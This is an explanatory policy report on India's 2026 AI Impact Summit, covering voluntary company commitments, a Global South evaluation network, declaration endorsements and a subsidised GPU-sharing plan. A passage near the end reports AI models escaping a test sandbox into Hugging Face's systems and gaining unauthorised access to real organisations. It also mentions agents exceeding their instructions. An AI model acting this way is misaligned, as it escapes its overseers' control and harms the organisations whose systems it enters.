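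Under the first promise, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI by the 2027 Geneva summit, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Singh described this as "sharing usage data", but a company that publishes findings still chooses what to count and keeps the data. Some signatories were already doing this and could keep the promise by continuing as before. Anthropic had been publishing an index of how people use its models for work since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September.

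The second promise, the one that matters for Singh's argument, is that companies will work with governments and local experts on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for languages and cultures that existing tests neglect. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) quotes that wording from the ministry, which also stressed "flexibility" in the choice of tools and methods. The published descriptions include no list of languages, no minimum score and no duty to hold back a model that does badly. A company that tested its model in Hindi and Swahili and kept the results private could plausibly claim to have complied.

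The Asia Group reports that Anthropic was developing locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations: Karya, which collects language data; Digital Green, which advises farmers; and Adalat AI, which makes tools for courts. At the network's launch, Crampton said Microsoft would fulfil both promises over the following year.

Companies are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), which grew out of the G7 process that Singh wanted in 2023 to fold into one global framework. The OECD framework is also voluntary and mainly covers how companies manage risk. In March 2026 the OECD was still piloting a second version. The deadline for usage findings was the Geneva summit, so a company that had reported nothing by December 2026 had not broken its commitment.

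### What would make companies comply

Amir Banifatemi, the chief responsible AI officer at the technology services company Cognizant, said at the launch, "There is no penalty of not being safe." He said companies do not treat safety as a cost in their financial planning and will not give it enough attention until someone makes them. Singh did not claim otherwise, but asked, "How do we enable compliance to those commitments?" and presented the network as part of the answer.

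A civil society network can test models and publish the scores, though it cannot fine anyone. If the tests are independent, this puts some pressure on companies that compete for Indian customers. Bhatia and colleagues warn that companies which open their models to outside researchers usually choose the researchers themselves, and that company policies do little to protect people who investigate without permission. They want legal safe harbours for such research and regular publication of the detailed results. They fear that the promises could otherwise become a box-checking exercise.

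The summits do little to ensure follow-up. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) observes that the series still has only an ad hoc secretariat and that each host sets the agenda. Switzerland will therefore have to decide whether anyone checks the promises that companies made in India. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long argued for AI regulation, told Nolan that "any commitments at all" were a good sign. He hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

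Public purchasing is a more practical way to apply pressure. Urvashi Aneja, whose research group Digital Futures Lab helped found the network, wants governments to use the network's test results when deciding what to buy. If a state health department refused to buy a maternity service that had not passed a test in the local language, the supplier would lose money, the kind of penalty Banifatemi found missing. This would work best in a market as large as India's; Malawi has far less bargaining power. It would also do little for people who use a free chatbot that no government bought.

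### The network and its five projects

The network has five founding partners: Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. The Asia Group counts fifteen institutions behind the launch. Aneja announced five projects for the first year.

| Project | Partners named at the launch | Planned work |
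|---|---|---|
| Multilingual benchmarks | Collective Intelligence Project, Karya | Tests of how models perform in more languages |
| Gender and safety | GxD Hub, Global Center on AI Governance | A classification of gender-related harms, for use in a database of incidents |
| Procurement | None | Support for governments that want to set conditions when they buy AI |
| Evaluation methods | ITS Rio | Methods suited to the Global South, including a study of effects on jobs |
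| Health information systems | None | A check on whether current AI tools are useful to clinicians |

Only the first project is the testing programme Singh described. The others reflect Aneja's view that benchmarks "as they stand today" miss many of the harms AI does to societies. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, went further and called benchmarks a form of power, since whoever writes them decides which harms count. He also warned that researchers in poorer countries lack the compute to test large models and usually have to study them from outside. Singh had talked about sharing tools and knowledge, but laboratories that lack the compute to run shared tests would get little use from them.

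Singh promised the network "all necessary support" from the IndiaAI Mission, and less than six weeks later the government moved him to the examinations agency. Aneja said India's AI safety institute would have a seat on the steering committee. Government backing could bring the network money and access to companies, but it might be awkward if the network found fault with an Indian model or a ministry's own chatbot.

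The network has published little so far. The Global Center on AI Governance lists the launch among the highlights of its 2025/2026 annual report, alongside a separate African hub on AI safety, peace and security. Aneja promised only to start the five projects within a year, so finished benchmarks may take much longer.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre and sits on the network's scientific council, raised the problem of overlapping networks, to which his own side had contributed. During the summit he had learned of one network in Africa, another in China and a third under the UN, all working on AI safety or training. He asked how many of them the Gates Foundation would want to fund. The summit added a proposed shared repository of safety tests for the Global South, which overlaps with the network's first project. Ravindran suggested that the networks coordinate and choose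 problems that no country can solve alone. A Kiswahili benchmark would suit this approach because the language is spoken in several countries, which could share the cost.

### Kenya, India and the network of safety institutes

Ravindran had first imagined the new body as part of the international network of AI safety institutes, representing countries with no institute of their own. Thigo told the launch audience that he thought Kenya was the network's only Global South member, which is right by most definitions. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Singapore belongs to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, but is among the richest countries in the world.

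India was not a founding member. Vaishnaw announced an Indian AI safety institute in January 2025, made up of universities and research centres working with the government, but having an institute does not make a country a member. Ravindran seemed unsure how to count India, naming Kenya as the exception and then adding, "and of course India, I presume." Thigo's remark suggests that India was still not a member in February 2026, and it is unclear whether it has joined since.

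The institutes have moved away from the word "safety". Nidhi Singh and colleagues recount that Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits Abhishek Singh's case fairly well, because he was asking for measurement. Membership in the network would give India a direct say in the next joint test, including which Indian languages it covers and who writes the prompts.

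## The 2026 summit declaration, shared computing, and talks with Switzerland and the UN

Singh's goals for the Global South at the February 2026 summit included cheaper compute and testing models in more languages. The declaration that governments endorsed there does not contain the words "compute" or "Global South". Singh pursued the computing plan separately, and in March he proposed it to Switzerland, the next host.

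### How India set the agenda

Singh told Swissnex that preparations began in July 2025. India and its partners then held about 600 events, roughly 500 in India and more than 100 abroad, to ask governments, companies, academics and civil society groups what the summit should cover. The summit had more than 500 sessions on seven themes. Singh thought the consultation gave countries a sense of ownership, which he named as one reason so many signed.

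That may be true, but a count of 600 events doesn't show how much of India's consultation reached the final text. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) credit India with opening the programme to researchers and campaigners from poorer countries, but complain that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They saw little connection between the public sessions and the decisions. Organisers kept civil society out on the day Modi spoke to heads of state and company leaders.

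### What governments endorsed

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, is short and has a section for each theme. In most sections, the endorsers state a general aim and then "take note of" or "recognize" an initiative connected with the summit. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times.

They recognise the importance of making AI resources affordable to all countries. They also take note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a non-binding framework for access to "foundational AI resources", but don't specify a sum or a date.

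The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration's section is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", and the words "safe" and "safety" appear nowhere in the text. In mild terms, the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that leave room for innovation, and welcome the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests and tools. The declaration does not mention loss of human control, dangerous misuse or testing before release. American and British officials had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, so the change of word may have helped bring both governments back after Paris, though this is a guess.

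Counts of the declaration's endorsers vary by date and by whether they include organisations. On 21 February, Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and MeitY gave a total of 91 on 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Adding the UN fund to Global Government Forum's count of "89 countries and the EU" gives the ministry's total.

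In March Singh spoke of 92 countries, and the Carnegie India researchers also counted 92, in addition to the two organisations. Later endorsements might explain the higher figure, but a government magazine still gave 91 in its issue for the second half of March (New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026)). The best-documented figure is therefore 89 countries and two organisations, as of 24 February 2026.

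The Global South is better represented among the declaration's endorsers than in its wording. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* puts 75% of signatories in the Global South and 35% in the Global North, which adds up to 110%. On the embassy's list, 42 of the 87 countries are developing or emerging economies in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific, counting China and three Gulf monarchies. That is 48%, compared with less than a fifth in GPAI by most counts. Twelve of the 42 are African, but Nigeria and South Africa are not on the list.

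### How the shared compute plan would work

A government that wants its researchers to have GPUs can buy the machines itself or help people to rent them. India chose to help with the rent. As Singh described it in interviews and in an article for Elets eGov, the scheme works like this:

1. The government runs a tender, and private companies buy the chips and operate the data centres.
2. Researchers, students and start-ups use the GPUs by the hour.
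3. The state pays part of the bill for people who build applications, and the whole bill for teams building foundation models, the large general models that others adapt.

By early 2026 fourteen companies had taken part, and Singh expected their investment to exceed 250 billion rupees in one year. By his count, just over 24,000 of the pool's GPUs had been installed. The state avoids owning chips that go out of date within a few years, but it has to keep paying the subsidy because users may lose access when it stops.

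In February 2026 Singh told Voice&Data that a GPU cost about 65 rupees an hour on average in India, compared with two to three dollars elsewhere, and that users got a subsidy of around 40%. He did not say whether the 65 rupees was the price before or after the subsidy. The table shows the cost in both cases for a university team that needs 100 GPUs for 100 hours, at an exchange rate of 90 rupees to the dollar.

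| For 10,000 GPU-hours | If 65 rupees is the full price | If 65 rupees is what the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| User pays | 390,000 rupees ($4,300) | 650,000 rupees ($7,200) |
| State pays | 260,000 rupees ($2,900) | 433,000 rupees ($4,800) |
| Supplier receives | 650,000 rupees ($7,200) | 1,083,000 rupees ($12,000) |

At Singh's global price the same job would cost $20,000 to $30,000. In both cases the subsidy accounts for less than half of the saving, and the rest comes from the suppliers' low prices. Some of the gap between their prices and the global one may not be real, because an average over many kinds of GPU includes older and smaller ones that are cheap to rent anywhere. To the extent the gap is real, another government could copy the 40% subsidy but might not attract such low bids without a market the size of India's.

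Singh told Swissnex that the summit's working group on democratising AI resources had proposed a similar platform for the Global South. He said the platform would need funding and cooperation from institutions such as the UN, the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, and that he hoped to have a framework ready by the Geneva summit.

#### Who would pay, and who would choose the users

If the platform had 10,000 GPUs in constant use, it would provide 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. At Indian prices, a 40% subsidy would cost roughly $25 million to $42 million annually, and a full subsidy, which India gives for foundation models, would cost $63 million to $105 million. These are small sums for a development bank, though far above what Brookings thought a new international AI body would need.

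The three institutions would play different roles as funders. The Asian Development Bank lends to countries in Asia and the Pacific, so its money would not help Malawi. The World Bank lends mainly to governments, and unless it gave grants, the poorer countries would eventually repay the subsidy themselves. The UN has little money of its own for infrastructure and would more likely contribute legitimacy and a place to negotiate.

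Singh did not say who would decide on access. In India the government decides, at least for the largest users, because it picks the teams whose foundation models it funds. A platform shared between countries would need another arrangement. If India hosted the machines and chose the users, a Kenyan laboratory would depend on the Indian government much as it now depends on American cloud companies. A committee of member countries would be fairer but slower, and it would have to weigh, for example, a Swahili speech model against a crop-disease project in Nepal. The US government might also influence access, since Singh acknowledged that NVIDIA controls much of the chip market, and American export rules apply to its best products.

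The summit did produce some preparatory work. At a session on the "compute divide", opened by Deepali Khanna of the Rockefeller Foundation, the organisers released a working report on computing resources, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. Singh was a partner in the project but missed the discussion because of another meeting. In March he did not name a site, a budget or a lender that had agreed to pay. He had set the Geneva summit as the deadline for the framework, so it was not yet late in December 2026.

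### What Singh asked of Switzerland and the United States

In his interview with Swissnex, the Swiss government's network for research and innovation contacts abroad, Singh thanked Switzerland for supporting several of the summit's voluntary projects. One was an online collection of AI applications that already had more than 80 examples from 30 countries. Others dealt with energy use and retraining workers.

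He also wanted universities in the two countries to help researchers and start-ups in the Global South get compute, datasets and algorithms, and he proposed joint training for governments and regulators. Geneva's many UN bodies made it a good place to promote the financing plan. He said the International Computation and AI Network, a Swiss-led effort to open supercomputers to researchers from poorer countries, had the same aims as the IndiaAI Mission. This is perhaps the most practical idea in the interview, because the existing network could test rules for access before any bank lends money.

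The interview includes no response from a Swiss official, so it shows what India wanted but not what Switzerland accepted. Swissnex's headline calls Singh "Ex Additional Secretary". His transfer took him off the project within weeks of his describing it.

Singh stressed business and talent when discussing cooperation with the United States. In South Asian Herald's *In Conversation with Rajesh Mehta* (2026), published before the summit, he said India brought scale, skilled people and deployment experience, while America brought frontier research, capital and advanced platforms. The article presents joint fellowships, start-up programmes and cross-border accelerators as the next steps. Singh also said India was shaping norms on safety, fairness and accountability "from a developing-world perspective", but he gave no example of a norm India had changed.

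The American position could make the computing plan harder to finance. *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (Mishra, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation in New Delhi, rejected global AI governance and urged countries to build their own "sovereign AI capability". The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder. The US might support a platform that bought American chips, but would be less likely to support one run by an international body.

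### Criticism of the summit

Critics most often complain that the 2026 summit declaration is not binding. Mishra objects that it has no means of enforcement and leaves companies to regulate themselves. Research ICT Africa calls its governance commitments "operationally thin" and says it offers no solution to the shortage of compute and capital. But *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, praises the summit for putting Global South priorities at the core of its discussions. Singh defended the declaration by saying that getting the United States, Russia, China and the EU to sign one text was an achievement in the current political climate.

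It was, although governments readily sign a text that requires nothing of them. The United States would almost certainly have refused to sign a binding declaration, so it is fairer to compare this one with a voluntary declaration whose results are checked. Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no such check. An annual progress report would take little work and would not force any country to adopt anything it disliked. India could have asked for one, and Singh's argument about broad agreement does not seem to count against it.

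Mishra also objects that India sought investment from the large technology companies it had previously criticised. A government working paper had proposed that AI companies pay royalties for Indian copyrighted material used in training, but the summit focused on attracting their money. Nolan likewise found the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Mishra acknowledges that India has practical reasons to work with many partners. Singh could add that seeking investment was consistent with his computing scheme, which had relied on private capital from the start.

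It is harder to say how this affects India's claim of sovereignty. Singh defined sovereign AI as systems that a country can host, audit and govern within its own jurisdiction. A foreign company's data centre near Mumbai meets the first condition, but whether it meets the other two depends on contracts and laws, which the declaration does not clarify. Hickok and colleagues warn that poorer countries could end up "renting Big Tech's models". The shared compute plan would reduce that danger only if its users trained or adapted models of their own.

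Critics disagree more among themselves about the turn from safety to "impact". Some regret that frontier risk now gets less attention, but Research ICT Africa thinks safety debates already dwell on it and ignore harms its region faces now, such as AI-enabled hate, discrimination and damage to elections. Governments left both frontier risk and these current harms out of the declaration.

Events later in the year weakened the idea that frontier risk is mainly a rich-country concern. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, cites OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped an isolated test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models worldwide. Anthropic then found three cases in its own records of models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations. Similar incidents could affect any organisation with a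 server online, whether or not its country builds frontier models.

### India's position after Singh left

Kirti Vardhan Singh, the minister of state for external affairs, spoke for India at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July 2026. According to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he said AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse, and that the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles. None of the three is in the summit's declaration, though speakers there may well have endorsed them. He also said countries of the Global South must close their "capacity gaps" before they can take a meaningful part in governance. This was close to Abhishek Singh's case for shared compute, though the IANS article does not mention that plan. At the same meeting, two coalitions of Global South groups made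 a related complaint about corporate concentration and unequal access to resources, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*.

By September the international debate had shifted to whether companies should slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of rival companies backed him. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India and China, met in New Delhi that month. Its leaders' declaration recognised AI's risks but, as MK complained, proposed no restraint on frontier development.

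India's IT ministry saw no reason to slow its own work. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) quoted unnamed ministry sources as saying on 21 September that the problem lay with frontier models, that India was "not at the frontier end of it", and that it had never necessarily meant to build such models. Singh had been more ambitious in March, when he told Swissnex that India was "a bit behind" the United States and China but would be able to catch up with the best. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) also thought that adoption and its consequences were India's more immediate concern.

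The ministry's reasoning is sound for India's own research, but it leaves open whether India should support a slowdown by the American and Chinese companies whose models Indians use. MK wanted India to seek a temporary agreement that would place independent inspectors inside the companies and set capability thresholds that trigger more testing or a halt. India would pair a pause with public-interest computing and local-language systems so that it didn't preserve the present hierarchy. Singh had spent February and March promoting both, but his interviews don't connect them with restraint in frontier AI development.

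At home the government did move towards regulation. The same ministry sources said that existing duties to report cyber incidents covered AI agents that exceed their instructions, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and content requirements for those reports. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI rules within 30 days (Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026)). Later that month he said AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). Only months earlier, the government had judged a law across all sectors unnecessary. He still emphasised using AI, repeating in November that India meant to become the world's "AI application capital" (Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026)).

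The paper was about a month overdue on 6 December, when Hindustan Times published *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The ministry attributed the delay to further development of advanced models in the meantime.
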